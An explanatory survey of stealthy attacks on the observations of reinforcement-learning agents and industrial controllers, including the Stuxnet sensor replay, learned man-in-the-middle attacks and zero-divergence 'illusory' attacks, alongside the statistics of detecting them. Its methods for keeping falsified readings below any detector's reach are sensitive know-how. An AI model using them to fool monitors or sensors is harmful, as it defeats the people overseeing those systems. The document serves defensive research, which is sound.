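# Stealthy attacks on sequential decision-making systems, and how to detect them

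## Attacks on what an agent observes

An observation attack changes what an automated decision-maker observes without directly changing its environment. For example, if an attacker makes a thermostat read 20 degrees when the room is at 30, the cooling stays off, even though nobody has altered the room or the thermostat's program. The attacks considered here continue over time, as the decision-maker repeatedly reads its sensors and acts, and the attacker can interfere with each reading.

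Two research communities study attacks on observations. One works on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to control a system. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists observations as one of five targets for attackers, along with the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy. The other community secures industrial control systems, and has had a real attack to study since 2010. In both settings, the attacker has a reason to hide, because a defender who notices the attack can shut the system down or switch to a backup. An attack is stealthy when a particular detector, or every possible detector, can do little better than random guessing at detecting it.

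### A pole, a cart and a few sensors

CartPole is a standard benchmark in which an upright pole is hinged at its foot to a small cart. A controller pushes the cart left or right many times a second to keep the pole from falling.

The controller is the agent. The state is the true position and speed of the cart, and the true angle of the pole and how fast it is turning. An observation is the numbers the sensors report about the state. An action is one push. The policy is the rule that maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The reward is a number that scores each step, which here is one point if the pole stays up. An episode is one run, from the starting position until the pole falls or time runs out.

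At step t, the sensors turn the state sₜ into an observation oₜ, the policy picks an action aₜ, and the physics, with some randomness, determine the next state sₜ₊₁. The return is the total reward of the episode. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines it as R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. The attacks below happen at test time, which is after training, when the policy no longer changes.

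A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, without the states. The agent and the detector can use only observations of the pole's lean because neither has direct access to its true value.

### From one altered picture to a run of altered readings

Attacks on agents grew out of attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Schott and colleagues state the attacker's problem in two ways. In the first, the attacker looks for the smallest change that flips the label, minimising ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) ≠ f(x′), where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and f the classifier. In the second, the attacker fixes the largest permitted change ε, called the perturbation budget, and looks for the most damaging picture within it,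 maximising L(f(x), f(x′)) subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where L measures the difference between the two outputs. An attacker who has the network's weights can find such a picture with little computation. The fast gradient sign method, the best-known technique, works out which direction of change in each pixel raises the classifier's error, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction.

A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture, but an agent's action affects what it observes next. In the pole example, the attacker adds an error φₜ to each reading, so the agent receives oₜ = sₜ + φₜ. The budget B caps each error separately, so ‖φₜ‖ ≤ B at every step. Suppose the pole leans one degree to the right and the altered reading puts it half a degree to the left. The agent should push the cart right, back under the pole, but it pushes left. At the next step the pole leans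 further right, although the attacker changed only the reading.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, a model that much later work adopted. (A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent in an environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Their attacker is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s) of nearby states. The agent acts on ν(s), while the environment moves on from s. They proved that a fixed policy's value under the worst possible attack can be computed in much the same iterative way as its value without an attacker.

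An attacker who falsifies observations can make a good policy perform very badly. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker swaps the reports of the first two states and reports the third as the first, and the policy that would be optimal without an attacker earns nothing. A policy that picks its actions at random earns more because its actions don't depend on what it observes. Zhang and colleagues also showed that sometimes no single policy is best in every state against the worst attacker.

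Their paper also proves that the loss under the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 19,800, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted perturbation shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

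Policies that withstand corrupted observations are still useful when the errors are small. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of making such policies. With perturbations limited to a budget of 0.05, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations to reduce the effect of the attacker's changes, improved results under attack by 61% on average, and training the agent against an attacker improved them by 10%. With a budget of 0.2, the improvements were 15% and 8%. Against perturbations of that size, the defender has to detect the attack and respond to it.

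The 2020 model by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the false reading depends only on the current true state, which was accurate for many attacks of the time. Such an attacker keeps no record of what the agent saw earlier, so successive readings may be inconsistent with each other, which can make the attack easier to detect.

### What attackers do

The simplest attacker perturbs every observation by a small amount, as above, but an attacker can also choose when to interfere. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues review, Lin and colleagues had the attacker interfere on only some of the time steps, and used a generative model to plan attacks that lure the agent to a chosen state. In the pole example, a false angle matters little while the pole stands straight and a great deal when it is about to tip, so a few well-timed errors can have the same effect as many and leave fewer altered readings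 to find.

Other attackers replace the observations entirely. In a replay attack, they record the sensor readings during normal operation and later feed the recording back to the controller. They need access to the sensor channel but no understanding of the system, and every reading in the recording is genuine. The attack's weakness is that the recording does not respond to the controller's actions. If the controller applies more force than it did during the recording, the replayed readings do not show the effect.

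An early version of Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fed false sensor readings to the plant's control program. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code. The malware infected the controllers that ran the valves and pressure sensors of the centrifuges' protection system, and put its own code between the control program and the electrical signals. When the attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them in a loop to the control program, and through it to the operators' screens and any software alarms. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect. Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out, and the pressure rose.

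Replaying the recording alone would not have been enough, because separate pressure controllers would have opened the exhaust valves. Langner thinks, but is not certain, that the malware overwrote the calibration of those pressure sensors so that any pressure counted as normal. If so, the operation combined a replay with a persistent distortion of other readings.

More than one analysis supports the replay. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, based on the security firm's own copy of the early version, also describes code that takes snapshots of normal running and replays them during the attack. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) had already noted that Symantec agreed the control program received pre-recorded inputs. The accounts disagree about Stuxnet's second attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet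 Dossier* says the malware played recorded drive frequencies back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his reading, the malware suspended the control program, and the last normal values stayed in the controller's memory. The pressure attack is therefore the safer example of a replay. How much damage either attack did remains unclear, since nobody outside knows how many controllers the malware reached.

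An attacker who understands the system can produce more convincing fake readings than a recording. *Learning-based attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2018) defines the statistical-duplicate attack, in which the attacker knows the system's dynamics and parameters completely and can generate sensor readings of any length with the same statistics as the real ones. In the pole example, the attacker runs a private simulation of the cart, feeds it the controller's actual pushes and reports the simulated angles. Unlike a recording, the simulated pole responds to a push as a real one would. Detecting this attack requires further assumptions about the attacker or the controller, such as that the controller adds a small secret signal, called a watermark, to its actions.

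Full knowledge of the plant is a strong assumption for an outsider, so the same paper also considers an attacker who starts without that knowledge and learns it. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a follow-up with nearly the same title, describes the attack in two phases. First the attacker only eavesdrops on the control inputs and the plant's state, and estimates how one state leads to the next. Then the attacker takes over the loop, sends the plant harmful commands, and feeds the controller a fictitious state computed from the estimate. The controller cannot detect the deception if the estimate is perfect. Otherwise, the false readings deviate statistically from the plant's usual behaviour, and the attacker can shrink the deviation by listening longer, though this has a drawback.

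*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how quickly the error in an eavesdropper's model shrinks when the system has finitely many states and actions. The eavesdropper builds the model by counting which states followed each action. The part of the error that disturbs the agent's value estimates falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the attacker has seen a given action in a given state, so halving it takes four times as many observations. The attacker also cannot choose what to observe. A good controller balancing a pole almost never lets it lean ten degrees, so an eavesdropper learns almost nothing about how the pole behaves at that angle.

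In these last attacks, which researchers call man-in-the-middle attacks, the attacker alters the readings from the plant, as in an observation attack, and also the commands sent to it. The defender can therefore no longer rely on the commands reaching the plant unchanged.

### Writing down a threat model

A claim that a detector works, or that an attack is undetectable, means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker and the defender can each do. A threat model is most useful when written as a list of answers. One for the pole might look like this:

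- What can the attacker alter? The reported angle of the pole, by up to half a degree per step. The cart's position reaches the controller over a separate cable.
- What can the attacker read? Every sensor message, and the weights of the policy network, which ship with the product.
- What can the attacker simulate? The cart and pole, with a model fitted to an hour of eavesdropping.
- Does the attacker see the agent's actions? Yes, as the controller sends them.
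- What can the detector trust? The cart's position, the pushes as the motor executed them, and the stored log of earlier steps. It cannot trust the angle, or the rewards, which the software computes from the angle.

The available defences depend on what the attacker can alter and see. A leaning pole pulls on its cart, so a detector with trustworthy records of the cart's position and the pushes applied to it can check whether the cart moves as it should with the pole at the reported angle. This check no longer works if the attacker can also alter the reported position. An attacker who cannot see the pushes cannot keep a simulation in step with them. A detector that compares current behaviour with past behaviour also needs a log that nobody has altered.

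The action an agent chooses can differ from the action the plant executes, which is easy to overlook. In Stuxnet's pressure attack, the control program issued commands but none reached the valves, so even an accurate record of the commands would not have shown what the valves did. Trustworthy information can also come from outside the computer system. Langner notes that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotor-speed attack if they had taken off their ear protection, because 164 centrifuges at a time slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped up again.

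Published models answer the questions quite differently, and it is risky to carry a result from one to another.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Franzmeyer and colleagues | Rani and Franceschetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters | Observations, within a set of states near the true one | Observations, in the experiments within a per-step budget | Observations and commands to the plant |
| Attacker reads | The current true state | The true state and the agent's whole history | States and actions, at first by eavesdropping |
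| Attacker simulates | Nothing during the attack | The clean system, from its true transition rule | The clean system, from a learned model |
| Attacker uses the agent's actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detector relies on | No detector in the model | The record of observations and actions | Reported states and rewards, against values learned before the attack |

Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that both sides know the rules and can practise beforehand. The agent knows that an attacker may be present, but neither side knows which policy the other will use. This assumption is a sensible default for a defender, whose detector would otherwise depend on secrecy.

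They exclude rewards from what the agent can trust because, in a deployed system, the reward is usually computed from the agent's own history of observations and actions, so whoever controls the observations can influence it. For example, the balancing controller gives itself a point whenever the reported angle is small, so an attacker who reports a small angle can keep the reward high even after the pole has fallen. They add that rewards are often rare or late, and a reward that comes only at the end of an episode comes after the damage.

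The assumption that the agent receives true rewards suits some systems better than others. A factory that weighs its output on a scale with no connection to the control network does get a true reward, though a slow one. Rani and Franceschetti build a detector that uses rewards, but in their model the reward under attack follows from the false transitions that the attacker reports. The detector can find that the reported transitions and rewards disagree with what the agent learned earlier, but it cannot measure the harm to the real plant.

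### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

A detector uses the trajectory so far to decide between the hypothesis H₀ that there is no attack and the hypothesis H₁ that there is one. It assigns every possible trajectory to one of the two hypotheses and raises an alarm for those assigned to H₁.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, is an alarm when there is no attack, and its probability is α. A miss, or type II error, is no alarm when there is an attack, and its probability is β. A detector can avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm (α = 0, β = 1), or avoid all misses by always raising one (α = 1, β = 0). A detector that ignores the sensors and raises an alarm at random with probability q has α = q and β = 1 − q, so α + β = 1. A detector is informative to the extent that it brings this sum below 1.

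The defender can estimate the false alarm rate α before any attack by running the detector on clean episodes and counting the alarms. There is no comparable way to estimate the miss rate β in general, because H₁ covers everything from a small change in one angle reading to a full simulation of the plant. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular attack under a particular threat model. For example, a detector that catches every replay may do no better than guessing against a statistical duplicate.

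## Why repetition over time changes the detection problem

A detector for an agent can use every observation and action so far, while a detector for an image classifier checks each picture on its own. Weak evidence adds up over many steps, and false observations have to agree with one another and with the agent's actions to escape detection. Repetition also helps the attacker, who can choose when to interfere, increase the error slowly and study the system beforehand.

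### Weak evidence adds up

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity whose true value the defender knows, and each reading has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker adds 0.1 to every reading. A defender who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can flag any reading more than 2.33 above the true value. This test flags a biased reading only 1.3% of the time, so one reading is almost useless for detecting the attack.

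A defender with n readings can add up the errors. The bias shifts the sum by 0.1n, but the sum's standard deviation grows only as √n, so the shift is 0.1√n standard deviations.

| Readings | Shift, in standard deviations | Attacks detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 900 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 1,580 | 4.0 | 95% |

Detecting a bias b with 95% probability takes about 15.8/b² readings, so an attacker who halves the bias makes the defender wait four times as long.

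The same method works for observations of any kind. For each new observation, the defender computes the logarithm of its probability under attack divided by its probability without an attack, both given everything observed before it. Franzmeyer and colleagues base their account of detection on the classical result that the best test adds these log-likelihood ratios over the sequence and compares the total with a threshold. In the sensor example, a reading with error x contributes 0.1x − 0.005, which averages +0.005 under attack and −0.005 without one. The agent's actions contribute nothing directly, because the policy picks them from the observations by the same rule in both cases, but they do affect which observation should come next.

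The figure of 1,580 readings is a best case because it assumes a test designed for this exact bias. A defender who doesn't know the sign of the bias needs about 1,780. If the sign is known but each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the 1,580 rises to about 4,700. If the errors are uncorrelated but the sum also includes 10,000 clean readings from before the attack, it rises to about 4,800 attacked readings.

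Adding up readings also magnifies the defender's mistakes. If the defender overlooks a harmless sensor calibration error of 0.05, the false alarm rate after 1,580 readings is about 37% instead of 1%. Repeating the test at every step causes further false alarms.

### Observations have to fit together

An observation that is plausible on its own can be impossible given the observations and actions that came before it. Suppose an attacker swaps left and right in the reported state of the cart and pole. Each reading is plausible, and together the readings describe a smooth motion that a real pole could make. But whenever the agent pushes right, the reported cart accelerates to the left. A detector that uses both actions and observations can find this contradiction within a few steps.

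Other attacks are harder to detect. If the attacker adds a constant half degree to the reported angle, the differences between successive readings stay correct, but the pole's acceleration doesn't quite match the reported angle. This mismatch is small at each step, so the detector has to add it up over many steps, as in the sensor example.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on sequences of this kind, using a simulated spacecraft landing. In one test, the researchers shuffled the values of some sensors over time, so that every value was genuine but came at the wrong moment. The best detector, which computes statistics over a window of recent steps, scored a random shuffled step above a random clean one 99.9% of the time. In another test, they replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, and even the best detector did only moderately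 well. They inserted these simulated faults into recorded runs. An attacker who tries to keep the readings consistent would be harder to detect.

Detectors with longer memory can expose other attacks. Stuxnet looped 21 seconds of sensor readings, so the noise repeated exactly from the second pass on. A detector that stores more than 21 seconds of readings could check for such repeats, provided the sensors are precise enough that exact repeats are rare in normal operation.

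The attacker also cannot alter observations that the agent has already stored. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) make this argument for a detector that predicts the current video frame from the previous m frames and actions. To corrupt that prediction at step t, an attacker has to start altering frames at step t − m. That means attacking more steps than the harm requires, which gives the detector more to find. They did not test the argument, since the attacker in their experiments was unaware of the detector. They also mention that an attacker could instead craft frames that make the prediction model predict a misleading frame, though they knew of no model that anyone had fooled in this way.

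The argument is weaker against an attacker who alters every observation from the first step, because that attacker needs no extra effort to start early. It also assumes that the stored log is safe. Even so, each false reading restricts the next one, since the attacker has to continue from what the agent has already observed.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker who can choose whether to interfere at each step of an L-step episode has 2^L possible schedules. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for schedules that do a lot of damage in a few steps. Ideally, the attacker would choose the steps and perturbations that minimise the agent's expected return, with a cap on the number of attacked steps. Solving this exactly is impractical, so they used a simple rule in which the attacker interferes when the difference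 between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold.

In the video game Pong, an agent's preference for its highest-ranked action over its lowest-ranked one is weak while the ball is far from its paddle and strong when it is about to hit the ball. The attacker alters the image when this preference is strong, so that the agent takes the action it would normally rank lowest. Across five Atari games, this strategically timed attack reduced reward as much on average as attacking every step, while altering only 25% of steps. Lin and colleagues argue that altering fewer steps makes the attack harder to detect, but they measured lost reward and did not test the attack against a detector.

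How much an attacker gains by interfering less often depends on what the defender knows. In the sensor example, if the attacker biases a random quarter of the readings, the average bias falls to 0.025, and the defender needs about 25,000 readings. A defender who could tell which readings were at risk would ignore the others and need only about 6,300 in total. Giving critical moments more weight therefore makes it easier to detect an attacker who strikes only then.

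Rani and Franceschetti find the same dilution in their model. If the attacker is active for a fraction ν of the time, the average disturbance in the agent's value estimates falls to ν times its full size. For attacks on a quarter of the steps, their detection guarantee holds only if the disturbance is four times as large or the value estimates are four times as accurate.

More recent attacks also coordinate the perturbations with each other. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose each perturbation from the earlier states, actions and perturbations. They compared it with other attacks on the game Breakout, averaging over ten runs. With full access to the agent's network, the attacks reduced the score as follows:

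| Attack on a DQN agent (a standard type of game-playing agent) | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 355.83 |
| Strategically timed | 57.68 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 34.30 |
| Perturbations coordinated over time | 6.56 |

The coordinated attack alters every step, so its advantage doesn't come from attacking fewer steps. The scores measure damage, but a more damaging attack can be easier to detect. In this comparison, the timed attack did less damage than the fast gradient sign method. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the critical moments.

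Choosing when to jam doesn't help on every system. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) studies attackers who jam a controller's communications, a cruder attack than falsifying observations, and compares one who learned when to jam with one who jams from the start. To crash 95% of episodes, jamming from the start took 30 control steps on both a pendulum and CartPole, while the learned attacker needed 34 and 35. On a simulated quadrotor drone, jamming from the start took more than 80 steps, while the learned attacker needed 31. The learned attacker hardly waited before starting, so this gain came from splitting the jamming into separate bursts.

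An attacker can also begin with a negligible error and increase it. Suppose the bias on the sensor grows by 0.0001 with each reading. Even a test designed for exactly this drift needs about 1,680 readings for 95% detection, and by then the bias has reached 0.17. The first half of those readings supplies only an eighth of the evidence. A detector that keeps updating its baseline from recent readings may do worse, because it can absorb the drift. Mittag and colleagues included a change in the spacecraft's dynamics that developed gradually over 200 steps, and note that the early part of the change is nearly indistinguishable from clean operation. Some of their detectors still scored the change accurately over the whole period after it began.

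Randomness in the environment also makes attacks harder to detect. If the sensor's noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, a bias of 0.1 would stand out in a single reading. In a noisy system, chance could explain the same bias in every reading. The attacker can also exploit random events in the environment. If gusts of wind tip a pole left and right equally often, an attacker can report a gust from the wrong side without changing how often each kind appears, though the readings that follow have to match the false report.

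Finally, repetition gives an attacker time to learn by eavesdropping, which doesn't change the trajectory and so can't be found by the detectors considered here. Rani and Franceschetti prove that, to detect the attack reliably, the agent must learn for a time that grows at least in proportion to the time the attacker has spent listening. Their detector achieves this proportional growth, but the required time also grows with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. This expression is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their simulation, and about 3,600 for γ = 0.9. The result describes long learning times, and they checked it on a system with only 11 states. Still, it suggests that a defender who stops learning at deployment becomes less able to detect the attack as the attacker keeps listening.

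### A deceived agent changes what it observes next

Observations, actions and the true state form a closed loop, so an attack can affect observations that the attacker never touched.

Suppose false readings have made the agent push the cart the wrong way a few times. The pole now leans five degrees and is turning fast, which rarely happens when the agent controls it normally. If the attacker stops here, the sensors will measure this unusual state correctly. But a detector that compares readings with those from clean operation will give these correct readings a high anomaly score, perhaps higher than it gave the false ones. The alarm correctly indicates that something has happened, but a defender who responds by discarding the flagged readings would lose accurate information about the pole.

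The loop makes damaging attacks with a small perturbation budget harder to hide. An attacker who can change the observed angle by at most half a degree cannot conceal a lean of ten degrees. Once the attack has had a serious effect, the observations show it. That evidence may come late, however, and it doesn't identify the cause, since a gust of wind or a worn motor could also have tipped the pole.

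Agents with memory can also carry the effect forward internally. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four agents that build a world model, a learned internal simulation of their environment. These agents keep a running estimate of the environment's state, which a false image can corrupt. The corrupted estimate then influences later decisions, even after the images are correct again. Early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful across the 20 simulated tasks tested.

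A test of a detector has to reproduce this loop. Inserting false readings into a recording of a clean run leaves the recorded actions and states unchanged, so the test omits the agent's response to those readings. Mittag and colleagues simulated sensor faults this way, but they ran faults in the motors and the dynamics live because those faults change which states the spacecraft reaches. An observation attack also changes which states the agent reaches, so a realistic test has to run it live.

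### Why a late alarm is worth less

More readings make an alarm more reliable, but the attack continues while the defender collects them. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the chance of recovery disappears. They attacked a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They placed a patch in the camera views, covering about 5% of the image, then removed it after a chosen delay and let the same model try to finish the task in the remaining steps.

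They measured the delay from the moment the patch began to change the robot's actions noticeably. On one set of long tasks, the robot recovered in 77.9% of episodes if they removed the patch at that moment, and in 36.2% if they removed it two seconds later. On another set, recovery fell from 96.8% to 39.3%. Without any attack, the robot finished from the same points in every episode compared.

A longer run of mistakes would reduce recovery whatever its cause, so the experiments also included random disturbances to the robot's actions, equal in size to the attack's. After two seconds of these, the robot still recovered in 89.9% of the long tasks, or 87.0% when the disturbance always pushed in the same direction. The attack therefore led to worse situations than ordinary errors of the same size, although the experiments don't explain why. No object left the workspace, and every failure came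 from running out of steps, so part of the harm was lost time.

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues left the patch in place and switched to a version of the model trained to handle it. Recovery on the long tasks was 47.4% when they switched after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% when they switched after two seconds, compared with 7.7% without the switch. The experiments cover one kind of patch and two sets of simulated tasks, so the exact speed of the decline may differ in other systems.

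A defender with such figures can work out how strong the evidence at each step has to be. This robot takes 40 control steps in two seconds. For a test on 40 readings to detect a biased sensor with 95% probability, at the same 1% false alarm rate, the bias would have to be about 0.63 standard deviations. Detecting a bias of 0.1 standard deviations with the same reliability would take 79 seconds. If a bias that small can do serious harm within two seconds, adding up evidence won't detect it in time, and the defender needs a better sensor or a policy that tolerates the error.

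### When more steps bring no evidence

Evidence adds up only if each step contributes some. Suppose the attacker mounts a statistical-duplicate attack on all the pole's sensors, using a perfect simulation that starts from the pole's true state. Every observation is then as probable with the attack as without it. Each likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum of the logarithms is still 0 after a million steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues express the same condition through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked trajectories is zero, no test on the trajectory can beat random guessing, however long the trajectory is.

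The total evidence can also stay bounded even when every reading adds some. Suppose the attacker biases the first reading by 0.1, the second by 0.1/2, the third by 0.1/3 and so on. This shifts the best test's statistic by at most 0.13 standard deviations. At a 1% false alarm rate, the defender would detect the attack only 1.4% of the time, even with unlimited readings. A bias that fades like this may do little harm, unless the early errors push the system into a state it cannot recover from.

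## Measuring how detectable an attack is

Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually measure an attack's stealth by the size of its perturbation. Control theorists, and more recently reinforcement learning researchers, instead use the KL divergence between clean and attacked trajectories. KL divergence is harder to calculate, but it bounds how well any possible detector can perform.

### Perturbation size is a poor guide

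A person may not notice a small change to a picture, but a small change to a sensor reading can still contradict earlier readings. Khazraei and Pajic (2022) point out in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that in a system without noise, a detector could in theory find any change to the sensor readings, however small, because each correct reading follows exactly from the earlier ones.

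Detectability also depends on the type of change. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who disguises harmful inputs as natural disturbances. If this attacker multiplies the disturbance by any constant other than 1, even 1.001, a test on the continuous path detects the attack with certainty, because the path's roughness reveals the exact size of the noise. Real detectors take separate readings, so they can't be certain. With independent Gaussian noise, detecting a factor of 1.001 would take about 8 million readings.

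Large changes, however, can fit the dynamics. Khazraei and Pajic simulated an attacker falsifying the sensor readings of a pendulum that a controller holds upright. The pendulum fell over while the controller received readings that showed it nearly upright, and the prediction errors that a standard detector monitors kept their usual distribution. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) adds that an attacker who controls the sensors has no reason to keep the changes small, and that stealthy attacks on control systems typically increase them over time.

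Franzmeyer and colleagues compared several attacks on CartPole, using a detector tuned to raise false alarms in 3% of clean episodes. Attack budgets are relative to the largest normal observation. Their illusory attacks limit the KL divergence between clean and attacked trajectories, and a perfect illusory attack keeps it at zero.

| Attack | Budget | Episodes flagged | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
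| None | – | 3.2% | 500 |
| Minimum-norm perturbation | 0.05 | 86.9% | 485 |
| State-adversarial, trained to minimise the return | 0.05 | 80.5% | 9.4 |
| Illusory, with a limit above zero | 0.05 | 1.5% | 12.9 |
| Perfect illusory | 1 | 3.1% | 30.1 |

The minimum-norm attack barely reduced the return, yet the detector flagged most of its episodes. The perfect illusory attack had twenty times the budget, but the detector flagged it no more often than clean operation. The 1.5% detection rate for the other illusory attack applies only to this detector, and a better one might find the attack. No detector that relies on the trajectory alone can find a perfect illusory attack.

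### The best possible test

Let P(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ in clean operation and Q(τ) its probability under a particular attack. The likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when

log [Q(τ) / P(τ)] > T,

where the defender picks the threshold T to get an acceptable false alarm rate. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that no other test with the same false alarm rate, or a lower one, misses fewer attacks.

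This is because raising an alarm on the trajectory τ adds P(τ) to the false alarm rate and Q(τ) to the detection rate. A defender with a limit on the false alarm rate should therefore start with the trajectories that have the highest ratio Q(τ)/P(τ), and continue in decreasing order until the false alarm rate reaches the limit. The threshold T marks where the defender stops.

The test requires Q, which the attacker chooses and the defender rarely knows, so it is mainly useful here as an upper limit on detection. If a defender who knows the attack exactly can't find it with this test, nobody can find it from the same trajectory.

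Khazraei and colleagues express this limit through the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is half the sum of |P(τ) − Q(τ)| over all trajectories. For every detector,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q),

where α is the false alarm rate and β the miss rate. The likelihood-ratio test with T = 0 reaches equality. Since the detection rate is 1 − β, the distance is the largest amount by which any detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate.

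Total variation would be the natural measure of detectability if it were easier to calculate. Its values at each step don't add up to, or otherwise determine, its value for the whole trajectory. Similarly, Patil and colleagues use the KL divergence because the error rates of the best test are generally hard to work out analytically.

### The KL divergence and its error bounds

The KL divergence of the attacked trajectories from the clean ones is

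KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)],

with the sum taken over all trajectories. It is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of clean operation, when operation really is clean. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical.

A useful property of the divergence is that it adds up over steps. The divergence between two sets of trajectories is the sum, over the steps, of the average divergence between the next observations given everything before them. For the biased sensor in the previous section, a bias of b standard deviations adds b²/2 nats per reading, so a bias of 0.1 standard deviations adds 0.005 nats.

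How detectable an attack is depends on how each reading relates to earlier ones, as well as on the distribution of each reading. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) shows this for a linear system whose controller predicts each measurement with a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings. In clean operation, the prediction errors are independent of each other and have a known Gaussian distribution. Under attack, the divergence per step has two parts. The first measures how far the distribution of each error departs from that Gaussian, and the second measures how well the earlier errors predict the next one. An attacker can therefore make every error look normal and still leave evidence in the correlations between them.

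A detector reduces a whole trajectory to a single decision, alarm or no alarm, and this reduction can't increase the divergence. The divergence between the decisions is therefore at most the divergence between the trajectories:

α log [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log [(1 − α) / β] ≤ KL(P‖Q).

Two simpler bounds use the same idea. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), which is useful when the divergence is small but uninformative above 2 nats. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality limits it to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 however large the divergence is. The table gives the tighter of the two bounds and compares it with the exact values for the biased sensor, which are easy to calculate.

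| Total divergence (nats) | Largest possible excess of detections over false alarms, any attack | Largest excess, biased sensor | Biased sensor detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 5.6 points | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 18 points | 3.0% |
| 1 | 71 points | 52 points | 18% |
| 5 | 99.7 points | 89 points | 80% |

The bounds guarantee that an attack with a small divergence is hard to detect, but not that an attack with a large divergence is easy to detect.

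### Error rates at zero divergence

Franzmeyer and colleagues write that α = β = ½ if the divergence is zero, which is a common mistake. With zero divergence, the detector raises alarms equally often with and without an attack, so the two error rates sum to one (α = 1 − β). The defender can still choose either rate freely.

In their CartPole experiments, the detector flagged 3.2% of clean episodes and 3.1% of episodes under the perfect illusory attack, so its false alarm rate was about 3% and its miss rate about 97%. They also asked ten volunteers to judge short videos of clean and attacked systems. The volunteers flagged 34% of the clean videos and 32% of those showing an illusory attack with a limit above zero, for a false alarm rate of 34% and a miss rate of 68%. The volunteers' false alarm rate was much higher than the detector's, but in both cases the two rates summed to about 100%.

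If an attack is truly undetectable, the error rates of every detector sum to exactly one, so a sum above one can also be informative. A defender could reverse all the detector's decisions, and the new error rates would sum to 2 − (α + β), which is less than one. Khazraei and Pajic count a detector with α + β > 1 as worse than random guessing, which is correct for the detector before its decisions are reversed. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the detector of Franzmeyer and colleagues flagged 3.1% of clean episodes but none of those under an illusory attack with a limit above zero. The attacked episodes scored as more normal than the clean ones, so a defender might also investigate suspiciously low scores.

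### Two definitions of ε-stealth

Throughout this literature, strict stealth means that no detector can beat random guessing and the divergence is zero. Most attackers can't achieve this, so researchers allow a small departure and call the attack ε-stealthy. However, they use that name for two quite different conditions.

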